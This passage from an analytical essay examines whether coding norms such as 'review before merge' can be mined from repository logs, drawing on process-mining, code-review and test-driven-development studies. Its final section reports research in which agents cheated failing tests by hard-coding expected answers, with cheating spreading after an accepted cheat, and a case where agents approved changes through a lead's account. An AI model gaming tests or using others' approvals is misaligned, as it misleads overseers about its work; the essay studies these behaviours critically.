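The first two rows leave out the commits and CI runs. With the issue as the case, the review of the first pull request hides the missing review of the second. Using the issue as the case can also make a reviewed merge look unreviewed. If the colleague had reviewed each pull request just before its merge, one after the other, the issue's trace would contain "merge, review", although both requests were reviewed before they were merged.

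An object-centric log, the format that PM4AA downloads, lets an analyst check reviews for each pull request and agreements for each issue. The analyst will find that the developer followed the second norm and broke the first. PM4AA lost this advantage by mining constraints with only the issue as the case. No log format can recover events that the tools didn't record or links that nobody made.

### Which orders a team can check

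Events on the server are the most reliable, because the server sets their times when they happen. How far a team can trust an order depends mainly on how much of it comes from there:

| Order | Source of the times | Can a log establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Review before merge | server | Yes, if people merge through the platform |
| CI before merge | server | Yes, if the runs still exist and the log marks skipped checks |
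| One change before another on the main branch | parent links | Usually |
| Test before code within a pull request | developer's computer | Not after a squash, and doubtful after a rebase |
| Issue "in progress" before code | server, after a manual update | Only if people update issues as they work |
| Local tests before commit | none | No |
| Reading or talking before writing code | none, unless someone leaves a comment | No |

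These rows only partly cover the unwritten step in the opening example. The issue tracker records the plan and the colleague's reply at the right times, but no tool records when the developer started to write code. The first reliable time for the code is when it reaches the server. The team can therefore check "reply before pull request", which is weaker than "reply before code". A developer could satisfy the weaker rule but break the norm by finishing the code, then posting the plan, and opening the pull request once a colleague agrees.

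## Whether a frequent order can be told from an obligation

Even a complete log with correct timestamps records only what people did, and hardly anything in it marks an action as wrong. A program that looks for norms has to infer what developers expect of each other from how they behave. For some norms this is impossible, however long the log is.

### Learning only from what people did

Gold proved that no method can always learn the patterns that finite state machines can describe from correct examples alone. Learning here means eventually settling on the right description and never changing it again. Cook and Wolf gave this proof as one reason for having an engineer finish their models.

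Some teams let a change go back and forth between author and reviewer any number of times. Others set a limit, after which the author must close the request and start again. Suppose a learner doesn't know which kind of team it has joined, and sees accepted requests with one, three, two and then five rounds of review. A cautious learner assumes that the limit is the highest number it has seen, which is now five. If the team has no limit, longer requests will keep turning up and the learner will never stop raising its estimate. A bolder learner concludes at some point that there is no limit. If the limit is actually five, nothing will ever correct this mistake, because every request with five rounds or fewer also fits "no limit".

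A cleverer strategy doesn't help, because any learner that can conclude "no limit" must do so after a finite number of requests. A team whose limit is the length of the longest one could have produced the same requests. A rejection would help. If a maintainer closes a request in its sixth round and asks the author to start over, the learner can rule out "no limit" at once.

Declarative mining partly avoids this problem because it considers only a short list of rules. For the four activities in the ten pull requests, a program could start with all twelve precedence rules and delete each one that any request breaks. Only true rules would remain if everything in the log were permitted and every permitted order eventually appeared. But developers make mistakes, and they don't use every permitted order.

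In the ten pull requests, this procedure deletes nine of the twelve rules. It keeps "open before CI", "open before review" and "open before merge", which hold only because a pull request has to exist before anything can happen to it. It deletes "review before merge" and "CI before merge" because each has an exception or two. A support threshold could keep them, but only by treating rare merges as mistakes. RepoNorm's search for counterexamples would have the same problem, since a counterexample in a workflow log may be a breach of the norm rather than evidence against it.

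### Prohibitions and enforced orders

A prohibition that everybody obeys leaves no event in the log. If the whole team knows not to merge on the day of a release, the log has no merges on release days, but it may also have none on the day of the office party, even though no rule forbids them. Because a mining program fills its templates with activities from the log, it can't propose a rule against deleting the main branch if nobody has ever deleted it.

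Traces that don't appear in the ten pull requests are just as hard to interpret. If a request starts with "open" and then contains CI, review and merge at most once each, in any order, there are sixteen possible traces, of which the log contains four. Five of the missing twelve are absent because they have no merge and the log holds only merged requests. The other seven, such as "open, review, merge, CI", may be forbidden, inconvenient, or absent by chance from a sample of ten.

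Perfect compliance is also ambiguous. Consider three teams in which a review came before the merge in each of the last 100 pull requests:

| Why the review comes first | What happens if an agent merges without one |
|---|---|
| A protected branch requires an approval | The server refuses the merge |
| Colleagues expect it | Somebody objects or reverts the merge |
| Reviewers usually respond before the author gets round to merging | Nobody minds |

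A team whose repository blocks unreviewed merges can have the same log as a team that reviews first for other reasons, but an analyst can tell them apart by checking the repository's settings. If the setting is recent, the analyst can also look at earlier merges. If 97 of the last 100 merges before the change had a prior review, the software isn't the only reason for the order, although habit could still explain it. Once the setting is on, nobody can break the rule, so the analyst can't learn whether people care about it by seeing if they object to a breach.

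A larger log can't separate the second team from the third. If each merge has a probability *q* of following a review, the probability of exactly eight reviewed merges in ten is

45 × *q*⁸ × (1 − *q*)².

The formula is the same whether people seek reviews out of duty or convenience. With 1,000 pull requests and *q* near 0.8, an analyst could estimate *q* to within about 2.5 percentage points and still not know why people seek reviews.

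Following the usual order is stronger evidence of an obligation when it is inconvenient. Suppose a developer finishes a small repair on Monday, the only reviewer is away until Thursday, and the developer waits. Assume that developers in this position wait nine times out of ten if the team expects a review, but only one time in five if they are merely used to having one. Each wait then multiplies the odds that a norm exists by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and three independent waits multiply them by about 91. This evidence can be gathered even if nobody breaks the rule. But the two rates are assumptions about people that can't be checked from the log, and a developer may also wait because a second reader often finds bugs.

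### Working back from a sanction

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, have studied how a newcomer could learn a society's norms by watching its members. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* assumes that breaking a norm attracts a sanction, whereas breaking a convention may not. Its method therefore starts from the sanction and looks for the act that provoked it, such as dropping litter in a simulated park. *Norm identification in multi-agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) introduces the Candidate Norm Inference algorithm, which uses association rule mining to find sequences of events that could be norms.

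Obligations are harder to infer than prohibitions because people violate them by leaving out a step. To infer an obligation, an algorithm has to compare the cases that ended in a sanction with those that didn't, and look for a step that appears only in the latter.

Suppose a colleague reverted both of the unreviewed merges in the ten pull requests:

| Trace | Pull requests | Reverted | CI before merge | Review before merge |
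|---|---|---|---|---|
| open, CI, review, merge | 6 | 0 | yes | yes |
| open, review, CI, merge | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| open, CI, merge | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| open, merge, CI | 1 | 1 | no | no |

The program first looks for what the two reverted requests have in common and finds, among other things, "open, then merge". The other eight requests also contain this sequence, so the program checks which steps they have between opening and merging. All eight have both a CI run and a review there. The program therefore has two candidate obligations, "run CI before merging" and "get a review before merging".

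At this point the algorithm would query another member of the group about which candidate is a real norm. The reverts in the log also hint that it is the review rule. One of the reverted requests had passed CI before the merge, so a missing test can't explain that revert, whereas a missing review would explain both. The test rule had the higher support, however. Two reverts are very little evidence, and the team may have had a different reason for each.

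People also revert changes because the code is faulty. A team might have no norm about reviews but revert any merge that breaks its website. If 900 of its 1,000 merges followed a review and 2% of those broke the site, the team would revert 18 of them. If 8% of the 100 unreviewed merges broke the site, it would revert 8. Unreviewed merges would then make up 10% of all merges but 31% of the reverts, so a program that infers norms from sanctions could wrongly conclude that the team requires reviews.

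*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of such a revert in Django, a framework for building websites. Developers quickly accepted a patch for duplicate database results because it passed the tests. They later reverted it after noticing that it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. The issue stayed open for almost ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. The developers objected to the code, so it would be a mistake to read the revert as a sign of a missing workflow step.

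What happens after a revert can help separate the two explanations. If the team merges the same code again after a colleague reviews it, the objection was probably to the procedure. If the author changes the code first, the objection may have been to the code, although a reviewer can also find faults in code reverted for procedural reasons. An event log can show this only if it links each revert to the original change and any second attempt.

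A single revert shows only that one person disliked a change and had the power to undo it. The expectation of review is more likely to be shared if several maintainers have reverted unreviewed merges by several authors and nobody disputed the reverts. The absence of a revert is much weaker evidence that a merge was acceptable, since it may have gone unnoticed. Because the method learns from breaches, it has the least evidence on teams that follow their norms closely.

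### Expectations in bug reports

Some developers write down their expectations while doing other work. Norms Miner, a tool that Avery and colleagues built in 2016, searches bug reports for such sentences. It scores each sentence in a report, giving more weight to words like "should" and "must" and to similarity with the report's title, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It then classifies that sentence as describing a broken obligation, a broken prohibition, or a request for a new obligation or prohibition, and tries to extract who should do what, and under which condition. One norm it extracted is that Ant, a program for building Java software, should regenerate certain copies whenever a filter file changes.

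The word "should" marks one behaviour as right and another as wrong, which frequency can't do. For example, a count of how often Ant regenerates its copies would not show that users consider it a fault when Ant fails to.

The tool's accuracy depends heavily on the project and on the step:

| Project | Valid reports | Precision of classification | Recall of classification | Norms extracted | Confirmed by two evaluators | Recall of extraction |
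|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 178 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 33 | 25 | 0.15 |
| Eclipse | 94 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 10 | 9 | 0.14 |

The figures of 0.73 and 0.74 measure only how well the tool sorted sentences into classes, on the project Avery and colleagues used to develop it. For Eclipse, a programming environment, the rules for choosing a sentence often picked the wrong one. The full process produced 34 confirmed norms from 272 reports. Current language models would probably read the sentences much better than the 2016 parser, which was trained on newspaper articles.

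Nearly all of the extracted norms concern how the software should behave, a larger problem that better reading would not solve. Avery and colleagues attribute this to their source, because bug reports are usually about programs rather than colleagues. The tool did find norms between people in a preliminary trial on a mailing list. Bug reports are therefore a poor place to look for workflow norms such as "get a reply before you write code".

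A sentence containing "should" also expresses its writer's view. The reports in the study were all closed, but maintainers can close a report because they disagree with it. Such a sentence counts as evidence of a team's norm only if there is some sign that others accepted it, such as a maintainer's agreement or a change made in response.

### Corrections during code review

Code review records a reviewer's request for a change, and the next version of the patch shows whether the author complied. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) examined 25,415 review comments from the OpenStack and Qt projects and found 1,539 reviews that discussed code smells, which are signs of poor design. Violations of coding conventions usually caused the smells, and reviewers usually suggested how to fix them. Some developers ignored the advice, so even an explicit correction may not reflect an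 expectation that everyone shares.

In *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?*, Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio (2021) looked for the effect of such corrections without reading the comments. They compared the first submitted and post-review versions of 27,736 patches from OpenStack, a set of programs for running data centres. They measured each version's cross-entropy under a simple language model, which is lower when a text is easier to predict from earlier ones. Patches resembled previously accepted code more closely after review, especially in Python, and accepted patches resembled it more closely than abandoned ones.

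This fits the idea that reviewers enforce local conventions, but it is indirect evidence. The comparison doesn't show whether a reviewer asked for the change or the author made it unprompted. A patch could also become more typical because the author corrected a mistake. The measure compares the text of the code, so it gives no information about the order in which anyone worked.

Yu and colleagues used language models to read the review discussions. Their program, DesignHunter, takes the comments in a thread six at a time and extracts each suggestion and its reason. It checks whether the final patch adopted the suggestion, then groups similar suggestions into a constraint that states the problem, the accepted solutions and when each applies. The program extracted 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers examined a sample of 374 and judged 90.4% of them valid.

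After further human checks, 1,787 constraints linked to 495 issues in six projects became the benchmark SWE-Shield. Yu and colleagues used it to test coding agents running on models from 2025. On the easier set of issues, the agents' patches passed the tests in 70% to 77% of cases but satisfied every applicable constraint in only 33% to 43%. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints. Review discussions therefore contain information about what a project accepts that is missing from its tests.

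The adoption check makes this better evidence than a lone "should", because at least two people acted on the suggestion. But the patch's author may have followed it only to get the patch merged. Yu and colleagues also noticed that some accepted patches by human developers didn't fully follow the relevant constraints. Either the reviewers missed these breaches, or the constraints are less general than they look.

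*SWE-Gate* (2026), a later benchmark, treats each review request as specific to a particular kind of code. Its construction process extracts the type of bug, the reviewer's purpose and the conditions under which the request applies, and uses the request only in code that meets those conditions. An ordering norm would also need conditions, because a reviewer who asks for a test before looking at a change to the payment system may not want one for a corrected typo.

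SWE-Shield has a more basic limitation for ordering norms. DesignHunter discards purely procedural remarks, and its instructions give "please rebase" as an example. That is sensible for a benchmark about design, but it would also exclude "ask me again once CI has passed". A program that mined workflow norms from reviews would have to keep these remarks and check whether the developer changed the order of steps the next time. The final patch doesn't record that order, so the program would need the developer's later traces.

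### Traces that people have labelled

The most direct remedy for Gold's problem is to have people mark some traces as unacceptable. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with expert-written safety rules for agents and improves them using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The labels could come from ordinary work, for example when a user approves or rejects an agent's proposed tool call.

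The system runs the current rules on the labelled traces and collects their mistakes. It tries to narrow rules that flagged safe traces and to broaden the rules when all of them missed an unsafe trace. A logic-learning program looks for the smallest set of properties that separates these two kinds of mistake. In one example, the initial rule flags any script that contacts the network, including nine harmless scripts that install software packages, so the system adds an exception for package managers. The system also missed a script that steals passwords, so it adds a case for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside computer. The system tests each edit on the labelled traces and keeps the best one only if it improves the score.

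Ma and colleagues tested this on 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with 1 as the maximum:

| Domain | Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Experts' | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 |
| Running code | After AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Household robots | Experts' | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
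| Household robots | After AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The experts' rules for code raised many false alarms, and their rules for robots missed two thirds of the unsafe traces. The labels corrected both faults. The paper describes these as results on traces the system had not learned from, but the robot figures imply 52 unsafe traces, which is every unsafe trace in that data set. A separate test is a safer guide because the system learned from 70% of the tasks and was scored on the other 30%. F1 in that test was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots.

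The safe code traces may also have been unusually easy to separate from the rest. Ma and colleagues had a language model generate them, with instructions to avoid triggering the security properties that the rules rely on. A developer's harmless commands could trigger those properties.

AutoSpec has shown little so far about order. Its rules check one event at a time, and the code traces average 1.4 events, so most have no order to learn. Ma and colleagues do motivate their work with a sequence: reading credentials and calling an outside service are each harmless, but doing one after the other may be theft. They leave rules with built-in temporal operators to future work and expect the same learning loop to handle them. If it does, a team could label traces like "open, CI, merge" and let the system learn when a review is necessary.

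*AgentGuard* (2026) also learns from bad examples, in this case abnormal runs of coding agents. It produces 15 conditional rules, one of which requires an agent running a check to preserve the check's target and acceptance criteria. Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that training an agent directly on data or penalties gives no guarantee of what exactly the agent has learned. Readable rules have an advantage here because a maintainer can read them and notice, for example, that a rule about reviews lacks an exception for emergencies.

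A label can show that somebody judged a trace unacceptable, which a frequency can't. It usually doesn't identify the offending step, because AutoSpec's labels apply to whole traces. A trace can also breach a team's norms without being unsafe. For example, an annotator looking for danger would label a trace safe if it showed a harmless change being merged without the expected review. To identify such breaches, the team would have to ask its annotators whether a colleague who did the same thing would have been out of line.

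### Asking about orders that never occurred

Labels cover only existing traces, but an analyst can also ask about invented ones. Cook and Wolf mention a result by Angluin about learners that can question someone who knows the answers. If a learner can ask whether a particular sequence is acceptable and whether its current model is entirely right, it can efficiently learn any finite state machine, including those it could not learn from observation alone.

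For the ten pull requests, two questions of the simpler kind would show what the team requires before a merge more reliably than any number of additional merges. The analyst could show a maintainer two traces that are not in the log, "open, CI, merge, review" and "open, review, merge, CI", and ask whether each would be acceptable on an ordinary day. If the maintainer rejects only the first, the team requires a review before merging but not CI. If the maintainer rejects only the second, the team requires CI before merging but not a review. Rejecting both means that the team requires both steps before merging, and accepting both means that it requires neither.

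The answers still come from one person, who may describe how the team ought to work rather than what colleagues hold each other to. Angluin's other question, whether a model is entirely right, is much harder for a maintainer to answer because it requires thinking of every exception. Mining can make the questions more useful by selecting orders that are common but not universal, along with the cases that broke them. The maintainer then judges a few real merges and can say whether the two without a review were emergencies, mistakes or nothing unusual.

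## Whether mined norms carry bad habits, and whether these can be filtered out

A whole team can expect a certain order of steps, and the order can still be a bad one. Developers get used to slow tests and hurried reviews, and a program that looks for frequent orders will find these habits as easily as the ones worth copying. Mining can fail a team in three ways:

| Failure | Example | Effect on an agent |
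|---|---|---|
| A harmful habit becomes a rule | Tests take an hour, so developers merge first and look at the results later | It merges untested code |
| An inert habit, which neither helps nor harms, becomes a rule | Developers always move the ticket to "in review" before they ask for a review | It does pointless work, or sets off pointless alerts |
| A good minority practice counts as a deviation | A few reviewers read a change before its tests finish, and catch bad designs early | It learns to avoid the better order |

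Mining can turn a team's bad habit into a rule that blocks the good practice. Suppose a team merges before running CI in seven of ten pull requests. The rule "merge before CI" then has a support of 0.7, and "CI before merge" has 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, a miner keeps the bad rule and drops the good one. A gate that enforced the mined rule would stop an agent from testing its change before merging it.

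In the log of ten pull requests used earlier, "CI before review" holds in six of the eight requests with a review, so a miner with a threshold of 0.5 would mark the other two as deviations. Frequency doesn't show whether those two reviewers were careless with their time or saved a colleague from polishing a design that had to be dropped.

### Bad habits in CI and code review

Some bad habits are common enough to pass any reasonable frequency threshold. *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado et al., 2019) examined 1,270 open-source Java and Ruby projects, with builds from 2012 to 2016, to find those that use a CI service without following the practices that make it useful. In 85% of the projects, at least one broken build took more than four days to fix. In about 60%, developers averaged fewer than 2.36 commits per weekday on the main branch, although the point of CI is to merge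 small changes often.

The researchers acknowledge that they took both cut-offs from the sample because no accepted standard existed. The average number of commits was 2.36, and three quarters of the broken builds lasted four days or less. Up to a quarter of broken builds will therefore count as slow however quickly developers work. If each one has a one-in-four chance of being slow, a project with only seven broken builds has an 87% chance of at least one slow repair (1 − 0.75⁷). This makes the 85% weak evidence of neglect. The durations are stronger evidence, since broken builds lasted about 20 days on average in very small projects, compared with one or two days in large ones.

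Norm mining is circular in the same way, because a standard taken from common practice can identify projects that do worse than usual but can't show that the usual practice is bad. Zampetti, Canfora and colleagues (2020) studied bad CI practices through a survey and interviews, so developers could at least say which practices they considered bad.

A team can also follow an order of steps every time and achieve little by it. Felidré and colleagues found data on test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, for 51 projects. Coverage averaged about 79%, but it was 4% in one project. Every change to that project could follow "CI before merge", and a passing result would still be almost no evidence that the code works. The paper also cites research finding that developers ignore some build failures. Adopting a CI service doesn't necessarily change how people work, either. Baltes, Knack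 and colleagues (2018) compared commits in 93 projects before and after they adopted Travis CI, and the only sizeable effect was a larger share of merge commits.

Code reviews can be superficial. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of pull requests in which 64.7% had no comments and 18% had a review amounting to "looks good to me". Another study it cites classed 14% of reviews as shallow. A review without comments may still be careful, since a correct two-line change may need none. But an event log records the same "review" whether a colleague spent an hour or two seconds on the change. An agent that learns "review before merge" from such a log learns to get an approval, which is easier to get than a careful review.

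Agents' work seems to get slightly less scrutiny than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. In the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's are merged without any human review. When an agent's pull request does get human attention, it is most often only from the person who started the agent.

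*Who Approved This?* (2026), the case study of the fintech start-up where agents gave approvals through the technical lead's account, also describes approvals whose conditions were missing from the log. An engineer approved two changes built by agents on the condition that somebody first fixed a misleading figure. The platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A miner would count them as two more cases supporting "review before merge".

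### Did rejected fixes depart from the process?

One way to filter out bad habits is to keep a mined order of steps only if the cases that follow it turn out better. Cook, Votta and Wolf (1998), in *Cost-Effective Analysis of In-Place Software Processes*, tested whether following a process goes with better results. They used the 159 telecommunications fixes from which Cook and Wolf had mined a model two years earlier, and compared the 141 fixes that customers had accepted with the 18 that customers had rejected.

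This time the researchers compared the records with the process the organisation prescribed. They modelled that process as a finite state machine, using the organisation's documents and interviews with its staff. For each fix, a program counted the events it would have to insert or delete to get a sequence that the machine accepts. An inserted event stands for a missed step, and a deleted event for one that was unnecessary or came at the wrong time.

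The program calculated two distances from these counts. The simple distance is the number of insertions and deletions divided by the length of the record. The nonlinear distance gives extra weight to unbroken runs of insertions or deletions, so one long run counts for more than several scattered changes.

| | Accepted fixes | Rejected fixes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple distance from the process (mean) | 0.65 | 0.72 | not significant |
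| Nonlinear distance (mean) | 29.75 | 88.58 | 0.006 |
| Code check-ins that came where the process expects them | 87% | 76% | 0.011 |
| Updates to the description of the problem (mean) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.005 |
| Days between the customer's report and the start of work (mean) | 18 | 68 | 0.002 |

Rejected fixes deviated about three times as far as accepted ones by the nonlinear measure. The simple measure barely differed between the two groups, so rejected fixes stood out for the length of their deviations rather than the number.

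The result for check-ins comes closest to evidence for an ordering norm. The organisation's documents required developers to check in their code before colleagues inspected it. Cook and colleagues concluded that the rule was good because out-of-place check-ins were more common in rejected fixes. But the result only just met their cut-off of 0.011, which allowed a 20% risk of at least one false finding among 18 tests. The test also treats 913 check-ins as independent, although they came from only 159 fixes. The percentages imply about 108 out-of-place check-ins in accepted fixes and 19 in rejected ones, so blocking such check-ins would mostly have interrupted work on fixes that were later accepted.

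As with the mined model, a difficult fault could have caused both the detours and the rejection, and here there are signs that it did. Staff updated the problem description twice as often for rejected fixes, which suggests they had trouble understanding the problem. The rejection rate also varied by developer, and the researchers suggest that some developers may have been responsible for harder parts of the system. They could only observe the process, so they presented their findings as correlations.

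After the study, the organisation introduced an alert for reports that had waited too long before anyone started work on them, and the rejection rate fell by about half. This is an impressive result for an analysis that needed only old records, but the alert concerned a delay, so the result isn't evidence for enforcing an order of steps. The study also had no comparison group, and the organisation had begun to display charts of its quality figures at the building's entrance, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention.

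The study also used a prescribed process, whose steps someone had chosen for a reason, whereas a mined model contains whatever people did often. The prescribed process matched only about half of the recorded events, so even the successful fixes departed from it a great deal.

### Does writing the test first improve the code?

Test-driven development offers cleaner evidence on whether the order of steps matters, because researchers can assign the method to people and watch them work. A developer using it writes a small test that fails, writes just enough code to pass it, then tidies the code and starts again. "Test before code" is one of the best-known ordering norms in programming, and its supporters expect it to produce better software.

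In *Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development*, Fucci, Turhan and Oivo randomly assigned students to write tests either before or after the code in a three-hour exercise. The 18 usable solutions from the test-first group had an average quality score of 87.4 out of 100, based on the researchers' own tests. The 16 from the other group averaged 89.9, and the difference was not significant. Within the test-first group, each additional ten percentage points of conformance to the method was associated with 0.9 more points of quality (p = 0.09).

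The same researchers found less in *Impact of process conformance on the effects of test-driven development* (2014), with 22 participants. Conformance did not predict code quality (p = 0.21), developer productivity or the number of tests. Its relation to test coverage had a p-value of 0.09, which is not significant under this paper's threshold but would have been under the other paper's looser one. This evidence is too weak to support much of a rule for or against conformance.

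A larger study, *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016), separates the order of testing and coding from other features of the method. It uses 82 observations from recordings of 39 professionals at two companies working on set tasks. A program split each recording into short cycles of testing and coding. The researchers checked how quality related to the length of the cycles, how steady that length was, the share of cycles that began with a test, and the share spent on refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

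Whether participants wrote tests before or after code made no important difference, and the statistical procedure dropped this factor from the best models of both quality and productivity. Short, steady cycles were associated with better code. Going from cycles of about 50 minutes to cycles of about eight was associated with quality scores up to 14 points higher, but all the features together explained only about 12% of the differences in quality. On average, participants began just a third of their cycles with a test, so the study provides little evidence about people who always do so.

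The paper's summary of earlier reviews is consistent with this. Those reviews mostly found that test-driven development improved quality by a small or moderate amount, but many experiments compared it with a method that used much longer steps. In two experiments by Pančur and a colleague, both groups worked in steps of similar length, and the order had no detectable effect. Writing tests first therefore seems to have no effect on quality when developers work in small steps, at least when quality is measured within hours. It might still help when requirements are unclear or when somebody has to change the code a year later, but these studies did not test those cases.

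A miner that keeps the orders with the best results could easily keep an order that didn't cause those results. If developers who write tests first also tend to work in smaller steps, the miner would attribute the benefit of the small steps to the order. An agent could then follow "test before code" by writing one enormous test and then one enormous program, and miss that benefit.

The professionals who refactored more produced code of lower quality, so a filter based on these data would discourage refactoring. But people refactor mainly to make later changes easier, which no test at the end of a workshop can measure. Fucci and colleagues suspect that many of the cycles counted as refactoring also contained new, untested features. A habit can thus look harmful, neutral or useful depending on how soon somebody measures its results and how well a program recognises it.

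### Giving more weight to trustworthy traces

Ordinary support counts every case equally. Outcome-weighted mining gives each case a weight *w*, which is higher if the case ended well, and calculates

weighted support = (total *w* of the triggering cases in which the rule holds) / (total *w* of all triggering cases).

Suppose both unreviewed merges in the log of ten pull requests caused outages, and the analyst gives them a weight of zero. The support of "review before merge" rises from 0.8 to 1. The support of "CI before merge" also rises to 1, because its only exception was one of those two merges. The weighting removes the bad cases but doesn't show which missing step, if either, caused the outages.

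Le Goues and Weimer, in *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*, tested a related idea on program code. Their traces are possible paths through a program, and the events are mostly function calls. They wanted to find rules such as "a program that opens a file must close it". An earlier miner, which assumed that common behaviour is correct, proposed 2,808 rules from a million lines of code, and only 13 were real. A later miner did better, but 89% of its proposals were still false.

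Le Goues and Weimer reasoned that some code is a better guide than other code. A path through old, well-tested code by an experienced developer deserves more trust than one through a fragment that a beginner copied last week. In an earlier version of the work, they had called this property trustworthiness. They scored each path on features such as how recently people had edited the code, how readable it was, how often the program was likely to run it, and how much of the project its last author had written.

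In 12 Java programs with 1.5 million lines of code, the new miner reduced the share of false rules from the earlier miner's 89% to 63%. A stricter version reduced it to 3%, a single false rule, but found only about a third as many real rules as the earlier miner. The scores also helped the earlier miner, which found all 86 of its real rules in the best-scoring 45% of paths, compared with 58 in a random 45% and two in the worst-scoring quarter.

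This is the strongest evidence that weighting can remove bad examples, but weighting has two limits when applied to workflows. First, the program learned how much each feature should count from rules that people had already marked as real or false, so the weighting extends human judgements to more cases and doesn't replace them. Second, a false rule can survive good filtering. The stricter miner's one mistake was a rule that a program that begins a database transaction must commit it, meaning save the changes. A program may also roll the transaction back, which is the right thing to do when something has failed. The rule looked sound because careful code mostly commits, but it would flag rolling back, a less common but good practice, as an error.

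The features may also mean something different in a workflow log. Following the example of the authorship score, an analyst might give more weight to cases handled by senior developers. But the comparison of written guidelines with practice suggested that in many projects these developers are allowed to commit without a pull request. An agent would then learn from the weighted log to skip reviews. Seniority is also a problem because some projects give experienced developers the hardest and most error-prone tasks, as Le Goues and Weimer note.

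### When urgent work distorts the results

Deleting failed cases usually changes the mined norms little, because most cases succeed. Comparing the failure rate of cases that follow a rule with the rate of cases that break it gives results more weight. This makes mining more sensitive to bad habits, but also to confounding, where something else influences both the order of the steps and the result.

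Suppose a team makes 1,000 merges, of which 200 are hotfixes, meaning urgent repairs to running software. Hotfixes usually skip review, and they fail more often because people write them in a hurry. Assume that review makes no difference at all:

| | Reviewed before merge | Failed | Not reviewed before merge | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | 760 | 38 (5%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Hotfixes | 40 | 8 (20%) | 160 | 32 (20%) |
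| All | 800 | 46 (5.75%) | 200 | 34 (17%) |

Unreviewed merges fail three times as often as reviewed ones overall, so the filter keeps "review before merge" as an effective rule. Within each row, however, reviewed and unreviewed merges fail at the same rate. By contrast, removing the 80 failures from the log would have raised the rule's ordinary support only from 0.80 to 0.82.

Confounding can also make a good practice look harmful. Suppose the team makes 120 risky changes, and a specialist checks 100 of them for security problems before the merge. Ten of the 100 checked changes fail, compared with six of the 20 unchecked ones, so the check appears to cut the failure rate from 30% to 10%. The team also makes 880 routine changes without the check, and 22 of them fail. Across all 1,000 merges, the failure rate is 10% with the check and 3.1% without it. The filter would therefore discard a useful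 precaution because the team only uses it on risky changes.

An analyst can avoid both mistakes by comparing hotfixes with other hotfixes and risky changes with other risky changes, if the log identifies them. But the log won't record everything that matters, such as a developer's private doubt about a change, which can lead to both an extra check and a failure.

Assigning the order at random would solve this, and it is easier to do with an agent than with colleagues. For some low-risk step, a team could tell its agent to use one order for a random half of its tasks and the other for the rest. But if one order actually reduced failures from 5% to 4%, the team would need roughly 6,900 merges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few projects have that many merges, and Cook and colleagues had 18 rejected fixes.

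Results may also become clear only later, or reflect something other than the order of work. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) cites research finding that nearly a third of agents' merged pull requests later need a bug fix or refactoring. A miner that counts every merge as a success would therefore reward many of them too early. A revert is a clearer sign of failure, but like other sanctions, it may be a response to the code rather than the order of work.

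### What happens when agents' work enters the log

Mining norms from developers' logs assumes that developers produced the logs, which is becoming less true. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that AI had written 16.4% of the commits that added tests in the repositories it examined. If a team mines its log again next year, part of what it mines will be its agents' work.

This can turn a weak habit into an apparently strong norm. Suppose developers wait for CI before asking for a review in 60% of cases, only because it is convenient. A miner with a threshold of 0.5 makes this a rule, and the agents follow it every time. The rate in the log rises to 80% once agents do half of the work and to 96% once they do nine tenths of it, even though developers still wait in only 60% of cases.

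Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without mining. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the error, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

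Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and shared a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. The file labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among these agents, 4% cheated when the file contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained an accepted cheat. The effect of seeing a cheat varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

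A repository's history resembles this shared file because it shows which changes a project accepted. Filtering by results would not have removed the cheats, because results were judged by the tests, which the cheats passed. The filter needs a check that the agents could not see or influence. Vaid similarly suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. This is a reason not to show agents rejected traces, even though those traces are useful for learning norms. The agents may need only the resulting rule. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

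The habit did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. These agents copied code from a file and did not follow mined orders. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a shared memory or a training set.

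A team could try to break the loop by mining only the actions people took. It would have to identify those actions, and account names may not be enough, as the approvals at the fintech start-up show.

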